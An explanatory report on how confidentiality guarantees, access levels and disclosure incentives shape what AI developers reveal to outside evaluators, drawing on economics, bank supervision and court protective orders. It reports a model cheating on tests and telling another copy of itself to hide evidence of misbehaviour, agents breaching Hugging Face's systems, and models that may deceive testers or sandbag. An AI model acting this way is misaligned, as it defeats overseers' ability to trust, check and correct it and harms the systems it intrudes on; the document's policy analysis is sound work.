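# Designing confidentiality protections that get AI developers to disclose fully to evaluators

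## What evaluators need to see and what developers fear from showing it

In AI governance, a developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models. An evaluator is an outside person or organization, such as an auditor or government tester, that tests a developer's models or examines its safety practices. Evaluators depend on information that only the developer holds, and the developer usually decides how much to share, based partly on where the information may end up. A confidentiality guarantee is the full set of promises, laws and security measures that limit where disclosed information can go and what anyone can do with it.

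An evaluator might ask for three things before a model's release: the raw record of the model's reasoning, an account of how the developer trained it, and a list of incidents in which it misbehaved inside the company. The developer has to consider each request separately, because a rival could learn from the reasoning records and the training method, while a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer would have more use for the incident list.

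In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw chain of thought (the text a reasoning model writes before it answers), a "railfree" version of the model, apparently without the usual safety restrictions, and answers to a questionnaire. METR credited OpenAI with not training against the chain of thought, since such training would give a model reason to hide its intentions there. OpenAI also shared internal incidents, including some in which the model told another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI kept a legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information (METR, 2026).

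METR needed information from OpenAI to assess GPT-5.6 Sol because its own main test gave no usable answer. The test measures tasks by how long they take a human and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The model cheated often, so the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. The higher figure is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR still concluded, from the long-term trend and from benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

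Some legal and technical terms come up in nearly every such arrangement. A trade secret is information that is commercially valuable because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A non-disclosure agreement is a contract in which the recipient of information promises not to pass it on. Redaction means removing passages from a document before a wider audience reads it. Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had redacted from its 2025 report on GPT-5: the wording of a checklist OpenAI had answered, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

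### Who evaluates developers

Nonprofits such as METR and Redwood Research do much of the best-known evaluation work. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that companies have provided access and tokens (free use of their models). Commercial firms also take part. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI engaged the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings and worked with METR and Redwood on a separate assessment of the model's behavior.

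Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that both have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. Developers have occasionally assessed one another, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes both companies as expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid questions about the evaluators' independence.

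### Why public information is not enough

Developers publicly describe their models, but in general terms. OpenAI's public safety documentation for *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes the training data as "diverse datasets" from the public internet, partners, users and human trainers, with "rigorous filtering". An evaluator who wants to know whether the model learned about dangerous pathogens would need to know which topics the filters targeted and how much got past them.

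Brundage and colleagues expect the problem to grow, for several reasons. Companies may run their most dangerous systems only internally, or offer versions with fewer guardrails to selected customers. They may also publish less about safeguards as criminals and states misuse AI more. Models may become harder to understand from their outputs, and some may deceive testers or underperform on purpose. The Hugging Face breach closely fits the first reason. The model that mainly drove it was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so nobody testing OpenAI's public products could have examined it.

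### Levels of access

Two papers from January 2026 set out scales for what an evaluator receives. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) looks at tests of a particular model. It distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and time, and combines these into three access levels.

Access Level 1 is black-box access, so the evaluator can send inputs to the model and read its outputs but cannot look inside it. The evaluator also gets versions saved during training, a "helpful-only" version that was not trained to refuse harmful requests, and the chain of thought, and can turn the classifiers (filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs) on or off. The developer explains which topics it excluded from the training data, what instructions and tools the model has, and, in broad terms, what its internal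 tests found. The paper calls this "minimal information", but it includes the architecture and measured performance of the safety filters, which would be useful to an attacker.

At Access Level 2 (grey-box access), the evaluator sees some of the numbers behind the model's outputs, such as the probability assigned to each word fragment. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on data the evaluator chooses. The developer also shares non-public settings for tools and data sources and describes its internal test methods in detail. This access allows deeper tests but also a new kind of leak, because an evaluator can use the probabilities to work out parts of the model's design.

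Access Level 3 is white-box access, which lets evaluators view and change the model's internal states and inspect the safety classifiers directly. They also receive a breakdown of the training data and how the company selected it, full internal test reports and transcripts, the thresholds at which filters act, and collections of prompts that attack the safeguards. A developer can offer many of these tools through an interface while keeping the model on its own servers. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model.

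The first two levels allow at least 20 business days, and the third allows more. In practice, evaluators have often had less time. For example, the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

Brundage and colleagues consider the whole company instead of one model. Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can support.

| Level | Duration | What the developer exposes | What can still escape the auditor |
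|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; chain of thought; some non-public information about the audited system; written statements by the company | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; unredacted safety cases; samples of training logs and data; records of computing use; past incidents; staff interviews | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs; long-running concealment |
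| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system, process or decision; internal communications about safety and security | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure; short-notice inspections; full access for several independently chosen teams | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

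An evaluator can rank high on one scale and low on the other. For example, an evaluator with white-box access to one model may know nothing about a riskier one that the company uses internally. Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the top two levels not yet feasible.

Developers favor narrower disclosure. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include leading developers. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" while protecting training data and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. The rule seems reasonable, since every extra recipient adds some risk, but someone has to decide what is necessary before the evaluator has seen the material. In a voluntary arrangement, that is normally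 the developer.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) provides some experimental evidence on how much access evaluators need. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied the auditors' size, how many queries they could make and how far they could see into the audited model. More queries and larger auditors helped more than deeper access when the task was to estimate whether a classifier treated two groups differently. Access was decisive for detecting when a developer had substituted a false response for the model's real one. For detecting lies by four large language models, only access to the first hidden layer was crucial. A developer could therefore sometimes withhold model internals and offer more queries or computing power instead. This does not work for company records, which the experiments did not cover, because an evaluator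 cannot discover an unreported incident by running more queries.

### Four kinds of sensitive information

Developers hesitate to show evaluators four kinds of information, each of which can hurt them in a different way once disclosed.

Commercial secrets harm a developer when rivals learn them. They include methods for selecting training data, techniques for generating synthetic data, and the design of the software that lets a model act as an agent. Charnock and colleagues point out that people who review several companies may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Theft is also a realistic worry, since at least two frontier developers have lost AI research secrets to it, according to Brundage and colleagues.

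Unflattering findings hurt developers through bad publicity. METR reported that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software setup. METR found the model's misbehaviour partly reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported it, which suggested that the company would also notice something worse. Journalists might not interpret it that way. The incidents most useful to experts can look the worst to everyone else, which discourages developers from disclosing them.

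Legally risky facts expose the firm to regulatory enforcement and lawsuits. A record that a company knew about a fault before someone was harmed would help a plaintiff, and Goyal and colleagues note a wave of litigation over chatbot-related harms. They also report that the Hugging Face breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, because the law defines "critical safety incidents" narrowly. A developer that shares such an incident with an evaluator may therefore be volunteering evidence that no law required it to produce. In other cases, sharing may itself break the law, because privacy law limits access to some datasets and export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing certain information.

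The last kind is detail useful to attackers, such as filter thresholds, known ways around the safeguards and descriptions of the company's security. Leaking it can harm the public as well as the company. An evaluator that holds this material also becomes a target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public models and had later probed its public-facing systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

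A single document can expose a developer in four ways. A report on an agent that evaded monitoring might reveal how the company trains its agents, embarrass the company, help a plaintiff, and show an intruder where the monitoring is weak. The right protection depends on which of these the developer fears most. Secure servers and strict access rules protect against rivals and attackers, but they do little against a regulator who obtains the report lawfully or an evaluator who honestly publishes a damaging conclusion.

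### Access, answers and full disclosure

By September 2026 major developers had committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examined how to make the results useful. This is difficult partly because people use "access" for three different outcomes. "Access granted" means the evaluator can use a model, open a set of files or enter a building. "Questions answered" means the developer has replied to the evaluator's questions. "Full disclosure" means the evaluator has everything that could change its conclusion, including unfavourable facts it did not know to ask for.

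The Hugging Face investigation shows how large the gap can be between what evaluators need to see and what a developer shows them. Three researchers from METR and Redwood worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in all. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), whereas the company's own report covered the days before and after. Redwood Research made clear that checking the claims in that report was out of scope.

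The first visit, planned for two days, began on July 29. In their first report, the researchers raised questions about how OpenAI had put the datasets together, and the company invited them back in early August. In their second report, they noted that the material was incomplete. OpenAI then provided a more comprehensive set of transcripts for a third visit on August 15 and 16. METR (2026) thanked the company and judged that the broader data had greatly strengthened the findings. The researchers received this fuller record more than two weeks after they first gained access to files at the company, and after they had pointed out the gap. The delay does not imply that OpenAI hid anything, since its own inquiry was still under way.

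Evaluators benefit from asking questions as well as having access, because a developer's staff must commit to a statement when they answer. METR received replies to more than two dozen questions for its review of an Anthropic risk report (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). METR also reported that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" about GPT-5 made it more confident that its test results were not misleading (*Progress Report*, 2025). But evaluators' questions reflect what they already suspect, so a developer can answer every one truthfully and still leave out the most important fact.

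Full disclosure is hard to verify because an evaluator cannot measure what a developer withholds, and the public sees even less than the evaluator does. Early in 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a range of non-public information. Under the terms described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the use of its information. Companies could also redact non-public details, and METR flagged a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR dropped some unflattering claims that it considered "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It stands by its conclusions, but readers cannot compare the published report with the private ones or with what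 the companies kept from METR.

For the highest levels of assurance, Brundage and colleagues suggest detecting selective disclosure by accounting for all of a company's computing power, sampling its logs at random, comparing its private documents with its public ones, and protecting or even paying whistleblowers. An AAL-2 audit can already catch a company that cherry-picks favourable test results, but it can miss a long-running effort to conceal something. An AAL-3 audit should catch most concealment, though Brundage and colleagues did not consider that level feasible yet. For now, an evaluator can report that it found no sign of withholding but cannot certify that the company disclosed everything.

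The same difficulty affects research on whether confidentiality makes firms more forthcoming in any industry. Researchers can count the documents, answers and incident reports that firms hand over, but not the facts they hold back. If submissions rise after a guarantee is strengthened, firms may have become more candid, or they may have sent more harmless documents. A leak, lawsuit or accident sometimes reveals what a company withheld, but these cases come to light because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often firms withhold information when nothing goes wrong.

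## How a developer decides what to reveal

Researchers cannot count the facts that firms withhold, so much of the work on why they do so is theoretical. Economists have mostly studied sellers, company managers and banks, but an AI developer faces a similar choice when an evaluator asks for information.

### Why keeping quiet can backfire

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, studied sellers who know how good their products are and buyers who do not. If buyers could not find out, good and bad products would sell at the same price, and sellers of bad ones would gladly say nothing. Grossman showed that this changes when sellers can make statements that anyone can check afterwards for free.

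In the example, a monopolist sells boxes that each hold between 0 and 100 apples. Buyers know this range and know that the seller has counted the apples. The seller may leave a box unlabelled or print something vague, such as "at least three", but may not print anything false. If a box has no label, buyers conclude that it is empty, because a seller with any apples could have said so and charged more. Similarly, they take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have printed seven. Buyers assume the worst that the label allows, so the seller does best by printing the true number.

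The same reasoning works for any kind of quality. The possible qualities can be numbered by what buyers would pay for each if they were certain of it, so that they would pay more for quality 7 than for quality 6. If buyers paid an average price in response to a vague statement covering qualities 3, 6 and 7, a seller of quality 7 would earn more by revealing the truth. Buyers know this and rule out quality 7. A seller of quality 6 then has the same reason to reveal the truth, which leaves only quality 3. Economists call this process unravelling. Verrecchia (2001), in *Essays on Disclosure*, a survey of the accounting literature, credits it to Grossman, to Milgrom (1981) and to an earlier paper by Grossman and Hart, and says nearly all later research on the subject builds on it.

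If unravelling worked perfectly in AI, confidentiality would hardly matter. An evaluator would assume the worst about any test result a developer kept back, and every developer except the one with the worst result would hand it over. Developers do withhold things, so the conditions for unravelling cannot all hold. Those conditions are demanding:

- The firm cannot lie.
- Checking a statement costs nothing, and neither does explaining it.
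- The firm has the information, and its audience knows that it does.
- Disclosure costs the firm nothing except the audience's lower opinion.
- The audience draws the right conclusion from silence.

Grossman acknowledged that some facts take too much effort to explain. A doctor might need to give a patient four years of medical training to convey the value of the doctor's research on ulcers. Developers and evaluators have less of this problem because both employ experts, but an evaluator with only a week may still be unable to check a long account of how a developer trained a model.

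### How silence survives

Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops partway if disclosure is costly. In Grossman's apple example, suppose every count from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and printing a label costs the seller the value of 10 apples. Sellers with fewer than 20 apples then leave the box blank, even though buyers reason correctly and value a blank box at 10, the average for that group. A seller with 90 apples will pay for the label, but a seller with 15 would be left with only 5 apples' worth after paying, less than the 10 from a blank box. A seller with exactly 20 gets 10 either way.

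Verrecchia considers the most convincing cost of this kind to be the loss of proprietary information, meaning facts that competitors could use. In some later models, the cost comes from competition itself, because one firm's disclosure helps a competitor decide how much to produce or whether to enter a market. An AI developer's training method is proprietary in this sense. The developer may refuse to describe a method that would reassure an evaluator only because a rival would pay a great deal for it, so an evaluator who treats the refusal as evidence of danger could be badly wrong.

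Firms also withhold facts that are useless to competitors. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers are reluctant to release information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. One explanation is that outsiders are unsure whether the manager has any such information. Suppose labels are free again, but there is only a three-in-four chance that the seller has counted the apples. Sellers who counted fewer than 33 now leave the box blank. A quarter of all boxes are blank because nobody counted the apples, and these hold 50 on average. Another quarter are blank because the seller is hiding a low count, and these hold about 17 on average. Buyers cannot tell the two kinds apart, so they value any blank box at about 33 apples. Even with a 99 percent chance that the seller has counted, buyers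 would value a blank box at about 9 apples instead of none.

Incidents inside an AI company fit Dye's explanation well. If a developer doesn't report any case of a model evading its monitors, an evaluator cannot tell whether none occurred, the company never noticed one, or someone decided to leave it out. A direct question helps, because a refusal to answer is more revealing than an omission. Some arrangements are designed to preserve this doubt. For example, the silent exit that METR offered companies in 2026 makes it hard for outsiders to tell a company that withdrew from one that never took part.

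Audiences may also be too trusting. Public Citizen's *Study suggests consumers assume product quality may be higher than it is* describes laboratory experiments in which one player could show a piece of information to another or withhold it. Players disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many of the recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The players who withheld information were right, on average, about what the recipients would do. An experienced evaluator should do better than a newcomer, but evaluators seldom get such feedback because they rarely learn what a developer left out.

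The law can change what investors infer from a firm's silence. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, modelled a firm that risks a lawsuit if it fails to disclose bad news. Investors can then take silence as a mildly good sign, and the firm has less reason to announce good news. They concluded that a stricter legal environment may be an efficient way to get information to investors, particularly when the information is proprietary. An evaluator could rely on a developer's silence in the same way only if the developer had something to lose by leaving information out.

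These models predict the direction of an effect better than its size. Verrecchia warns that results in this literature are highly sensitive to their assumptions, and says the field has no central theory.

### How a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Unlike the firm in the examples so far, a developer has some control over what it knows, because it chooses which tests to run. A duty to hand over the results can affect that choice. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Buyers would pay $100 for a safe one, nothing for a dangerous one, and $50 if nobody knew. Under a duty to publish every result, a firm that tests gets $100 half the time and nothing the other half. That averages $50, the same as it would get without testing, so it has no reason to pay for a test.

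Now suppose the firm can keep quiet about a bad result, and buyers expect half of all firms to test. Buyers who hear nothing will pay about $33, because two in three silent firms did not test and one in three is hiding a dangerous product. A firm that tests gets $100 if its product is safe and $33 if it is dangerous, or about $67 on average, while a firm that does not test gets $33. Testing is now worth about $33 to the firm because it can hide a bad result.

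In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) worked out a fuller version in which firms face different testing costs and set their own prices. Testing has some value in their model even when disclosure is mandatory, because a firm can adjust its price to the risk it discovers. But testing is worth more to a firm that can stay silent, so firms test more under voluntary disclosure. Either rule can be better for society, because mandatory disclosure makes better use of what firms already know, while the extra testing under voluntary disclosure brings buyers more good news.

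That exchange is less attractive for an evaluator of AI models, who mainly needs the bad news. More private testing could still help, because an AI developer that gets a bad result can retrain the model, add safeguards or cancel the release, whereas a firm in Polinsky and Shavell's basic model cannot make its product safer.

Economists broadly agree that the freedom to stay silent encourages firms to investigate, but they disagree about whether the extra investigation is worthwhile. In an early model by Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), described in Verrecchia's survey, a manager decides whether to gather information that would fully reveal the firm's prospects. Gathering it costs nothing, so expense cannot be the reason for remaining ignorant. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, found that voluntary disclosure leads people to spend too much on acquiring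 information. He concluded that mandatory disclosure is the better rule for sellers, and that only buyers might need the right to keep quiet. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, however, finds that when owners know more than buyers even before investigating, a duty to disclose no longer gives the best outcome, and voluntary disclosure can be better under certain conditions. AI developers resemble these owners because their staff know a good deal about a model before formal testing begins.

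Penalties for nondisclosure do not remove the problem, because a firm can avoid them by staying ignorant. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* considers a seller who may owe buyers the difference between what they paid and what they would have paid had they known the truth. A seller who discloses everything it learns is not liable, but neither is one who learns nothing, so one version of the model lets the seller influence its own chance of becoming informed.

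Governments can respond by requiring the tests themselves. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control what firms find out, a duty to disclose would not reduce testing. Actual rules leave large gaps. American bicycle makers must test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke. Regulators do not know enough to list every useful test, and this problem is likely to be worse for AI, where new risks appear with each generation of models. Evaluators who run their own tests depend less on what the developer chose to investigate.

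Liability for harm can also affect whether disclosure rules matter. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, consumers then do not need to know the risk, because the firm will compensate them in full, and it makes no difference whether disclosure is mandatory. This would not hold for a disaster too large for a developer to pay for.

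### What happens when a supervisor publishes

An evaluator can learn a great deal while publishing very little, as bank supervisors have done for decades. Their experience provides a direct argument for confidentiality. Examiners in the United States visit every bank at least once a year, or every 18 months for some small banks. They score its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from one (best) to five, and combine the scores into an overall CAMELS rating. The bank may not disclose the examination report without the supervisor's permission.

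Prescott (2008), in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, argued that there are good reasons for supervisors to keep what they learn about banks secret. Prescott and Slivinski (2009), in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*, set out the argument for a general audience. A supervisor cannot see everything inside a bank, so it relies partly on what the bank provides. A weak bank that tells the truth already has to deal with the supervisor's response. If the supervisor also publishes what it learned, the bank must face the market's reaction as well. Strong banks have little to fear from publication, so it mainly hurts weak banks, whose candour the supervisor most needs. The supervisor then ends up with worse information or has to spend more to get the same information.

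Prescott argues that letting banks choose whether to publish their ratings has the same effect as having the supervisor publish them, through a process called unravelling. A bank with the best rating would announce it, and investors would then think less of every bank that stayed quiet. The best of the remaining banks would announce theirs too, and so on until all but perhaps the weakest had done so. A weak bank would expect this before the examination started and would be just as guarded as if the supervisor were going to publish. The law therefore has to prohibit both the bank and the supervisor from disclosing the rating.

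If a confidentiality guarantee binds only the evaluator, AI developers can still advertise good reviews, and readers will start to wonder about the companies that don't. Developers with something to hide would then have reason to be less frank during the review. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which deals with outside assessors who work inside a developer, describes a similar trade-off. If nothing about a review becomes public, developers may be more willing to host assessors, but others cannot judge the review's scope or quality, and developers feel no public pressure to fix serious problems. The paper also suggests that a standard rating system could help readers compare companies. On Prescott's reasoning, the easier the ratings are to compare, the more a poor one would hurt the developer.

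Prescott and Slivinski made an exception for the stress tests of 2009, in which the US government examined whether the 19 largest banks could survive a continued severe downturn. The government wanted to restore investors' confidence, which it could not do by keeping the results secret. AI evaluations are often meant both to help the developer find faults and to provide a credible statement that its model is safe. It is hard to write one report that describes the faults frankly and also reassures the public.

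The economists Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt object in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* that Prescott leaves out the benefits of publication, such as investor pressure on badly run banks. They also note that banks in Prescott's model have a reason to mislead supervisors even when nothing becomes public, so supervisors need penalties for dishonesty anyway. They would increase those penalties and publish the ratings. They add that secrecy protects supervisors as well as banks. Examiners told them that fear of being wrong can delay a downgrade for several quarters, and Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors struggled for more than 18 months before the bank collapsed in 2023. Mehran and Spatt point out that a 2024 leak about weak ratings at 11 of 22 large banks caused no run on any of them.

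The leak shows that publication does not always cause a panic, but it is weak evidence about candour, because the banks expected secrecy when they spoke to their examiners. The case for higher penalties also depends on whether supervisors would impose them. Berlin (2015), in *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*, assumed that they would not, reasoning that a regulator who cares about the economy would find it hard to impose hugely wasteful punishments for a misleading report.

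Berlin also changed Prescott's model by letting investors see when a regulator makes a bank raise more capital, even if the examination itself stays secret. In Prescott's version, nobody outside sees what the supervisor does about a weak bank. Under Berlin's assumption, honesty hurts a weak bank despite the secrecy, so the regulator has to reward it with leniency. Let *m* be the chance that the regulator detects a false claim of strength, *s* the chance that a bank claiming to be strong avoids a capital requirement if the regulator detects nothing, and *w* the chance that a bank admitting weakness avoids one. Weak banks tell the truth only if *w* is at least (1 − *m*) × *s*. If the regulator catches 60 percent of false claims and never imposes a capital requirement on an apparently strong bank, it must exempt at least 40 percent of the honest weak banks.

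This leniency leaves some risky banks with too little capital, so investors charge all banks more for loans. Berlin therefore found that secrecy is not always best, and that publication is more likely to be better when the regulator's model of the banks is inaccurate. If regulators could impose very large penalties, however, secrecy would always be better in Berlin's model, because they could obtain the truth at almost no cost. Mehran and Spatt conclude that large penalties favor publication, because they count investor pressure as a benefit, which Berlin's model leaves out. Anyone applying the argument to AI would have to decide how much good public pressure does, and would need a penalty that developers take seriously.

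Berlin's point about visible action also applies to AI evaluators. If an evaluator keeps a report secret but the developer then delays a release or adds an obvious restriction, outsiders can guess what the report contained. A developer that foresees this may withhold information even when it trusts the evaluator completely.

### When a regulator gains by knowing less

In *Regulating a Model*, Leitner and Yilmaz (2017) found cases in which a regulator should not look at everything, even if it could do so for free. They studied banks that build their own statistical models of risk and show some of them to a regulator, who decides whether a bank may make an investment. Closer monitoring reveals more of what the bank knows but also gives the bank a reason to find out less.

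In one numerical example, a bank owes $1 and is considering a risky project, and four situations are equally likely. The bank's shareholders do not bear the full loss if the bank fails, so they would sometimes gain from a project that loses money overall.

| Situation | Project's overall gain or loss | Gain or loss to shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.80 | −$0.17 |
| 2 | −$0.20 | +$0.22 |
| 3 | −$0.20 | −$0.08 |
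| 4 | +$0.60 | +$0.60 |

The bank can run a detailed analysis that identifies the exact situation, or a rough one that shows only whether it is situation 1. Suppose the regulator sees everything. If the bank runs the detailed analysis, the regulator will permit the project only in situation 4, and shareholders can expect to gain $0.15. If the bank runs the rough analysis, the regulator will permit the project in situations 2, 3 and 4, because the project is profitable on average across them. Shareholders can then expect to gain $0.185, so the bank chooses the rough analysis.

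If the regulator agrees not to look beyond the rough analysis, the bank runs both analyses, shows the regulator the rough one, and uses the detailed one to avoid situation 3, where its own shareholders would lose. The expected overall gain from the project rises from $0.05 to $0.10, so the regulator does better by leaving the bank some privacy.

The result reverses if the bank owes only $0.80. Its shareholders then bear more of the losses, and accurate information is valuable enough to the bank that it runs the detailed analysis even under full monitoring. The regulator should therefore look at everything, and the expected overall gain is $0.15. More generally, Leitner and Yilmaz found that full monitoring is best when the bank gains either a great deal or very little from its own information. A bank that gains a great deal will produce the information however closely it is monitored, while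 one that gains very little would produce it only if monitoring were so light that the regulator would learn almost nothing.

This suggests that evaluators can safely demand information an AI developer needs for its own business, such as records of how reliably a model completes customers' tasks. Privacy matters more for exploratory safety work that the developer could abandon without much commercial loss. Leitner and Yilmaz's model is not a general argument for less monitoring, however, and they also cite evidence that banks understate their risks. When German banks began using internal models to set their capital requirements, they reported lower default risks on the loans those models covered, yet charged higher interest on them, and more of the loans defaulted.

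### A worked example

A simple inequality brings these considerations together. Call each way in which disclosed information can hurt the firm, such as a lawsuit or a leak to a rival, a route of harm. For each route, let *p* be the chance that disclosure leads to harm and *L* the resulting loss. Let *q* be the chance that someone discovers an omission and *P* the penalty that follows. A firm that cares only about expected cost discloses an item when

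*qP* > *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + …

where the right-hand side adds up all the routes. The following example is invented, and so are all its figures. A developer holds two items that an evaluator would want. One is a bad test result, which carries a 20 percent chance of lawsuits costing $50 million and a 10 percent chance of publicity costing $20 million. The other is a training method, which carries a 2 percent chance of reaching a rival at a cost of $1 billion. The penalty for an omission is $40 million, and the chance of discovery is 10 percent unless the table gives another figure.

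| Item and protection | Expected harm from disclosure | Expected penalty for withholding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad result, no protection | $10m + $2m = $12m | $4m | Withhold |
| Bad result, publicity risk halved | $10m + $1m = $11m | $4m | Withhold |
| Bad result, use limit cuts lawsuit risk to 5% | $2.5m + $2m = $4.5m | $4m | Withhold |
| Bad result, same use limit, 30% chance of discovery | $4.5m | $12m | Disclose |
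| Training method, no protection | $20m | $4m | Withhold |
| Training method, secure room cuts leak risk to 0.2% | $2m | $4m | Disclose |

A use limit is a rule that forbids people who receive information for one purpose, such as a safety review, from using it for another, such as a lawsuit. It removes most of the expected harm from disclosing the bad test result, because lawsuits account for $10 million of the $12 million. It does not protect the training method, which the developer fears losing to a competitor. The secure room protects the method but would not stop a court from ordering the developer to produce the test result. Each protection addresses only one source of harm, so a developer can receive several protections and still have good reason to withhold information.

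Small protections can matter once a larger one is in place. Halving the publicity risk would not by itself get the developer to disclose, but together with the use limit it reduces the expected harm from disclosing the bad result to $3.5 million. The developer would then disclose even at the original 10 percent chance of discovery. Better detection also has limits, since raising the chance of discovery to 30 percent without any protection would bring the expected penalty to $12 million, equal to the expected harm, and leave the developer indifferent between disclosing and withholding.

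Real developers cannot estimate these chances so precisely. The inequality also leaves out anything they gain from being open, such as an evaluator's trust, and anything the evaluator infers from silence. The second omission is reasonable for a fact the evaluator does not suspect, but less so for the answer to a direct question. In a voluntary evaluation, *P* may be little more than embarrassment.

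The inequality also applies only to information that already exists. Suppose the developer has not yet run the test and expects a 30 percent chance of a bad result. With no protection and a 10 percent chance of discovery, it would withhold a bad result and face an expected penalty of $4 million, which adds $1.2 million to the expected cost of testing. If the chance of discovery rises to 30 percent, a bad result costs $12 million whether or not the developer discloses it, and the added cost of testing triples to $3.6 million. If the use limit also applies, the developer discloses at an expected cost of $4.5 million, and the added cost of testing is only $1.35 million. Stricter detection alone could therefore lead the developer to skip the test, but adding a use limit would keep its incentive to test almost the same as before.

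## Limits on who may see the information: evidence from court protective orders

During discovery, the pretrial stage of an American lawsuit, each side has to give relevant documents to the other, even when the two are direct competitors. A judge can issue a protective order, which limits who may see this material and what they may do with it. Judges have issued such orders for decades, so there is a long record of what happens when a confidentiality guarantee works mainly by restricting who may read the material.

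### How a protective order works

Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge issue a protective order "for good cause". The judge can forbid disclosure of some material or require that a trade secret "be revealed only in a specified way" (Rule 26(c), quoted in *Biazari v. Capital Safety, Inc. et al*). The side that wants secrecy must first try to settle the matter privately and must then justify the secrecy, according to *Confidential Discovery*, a guide from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency.

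Lawyers can start from a template such as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents, Highly Sensitive Confidential Information*. Under this model, the company that produces a document labels every page containing protected material. "Confidential" pages may go to the other side's outside lawyers, its experts, and any employees who need them for the case. "Highly Confidential – Attorneys' Eyes Only" pages are kept from the other side's managers and engineers. This label is for material that would create a substantial risk of serious harm if the other side itself saw it, and where no milder measure would prevent that harm. An optional label covers source code. Experts cannot be past or current employees of either side or of a competitor, or expect to become one.

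People on the opposing side who read the material sign an undertaking and may use what they read only for that lawsuit. The restrictions cover copies, summaries and conversations about the material, and they continue after the case ends.

Companies label their own documents, so they are tempted to mark information as confidential when it does not qualify. The model order prohibits mass labelling and allows the judge to punish it. The other side can challenge a label by giving written reasons, and the two sides must speak to each other within 14 days. If they cannot agree, the company must ask the judge to uphold the label, normally within 21 days of the challenge, or the label lapses. The company has to prove that the label is justified, but the document stays protected until the judge rules. Anyone who breaks the order may have to pay the other side's costs or face proceedings for contempt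 of court.

### The strictest terms

A reader who has a copy of a document can lose it or pass it on. Litigants often agree that the other side's experts will read source code on an isolated computer and print only limited extracts. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) reports that in The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, the court allowed the newspaper to examine ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room with no internet connection.

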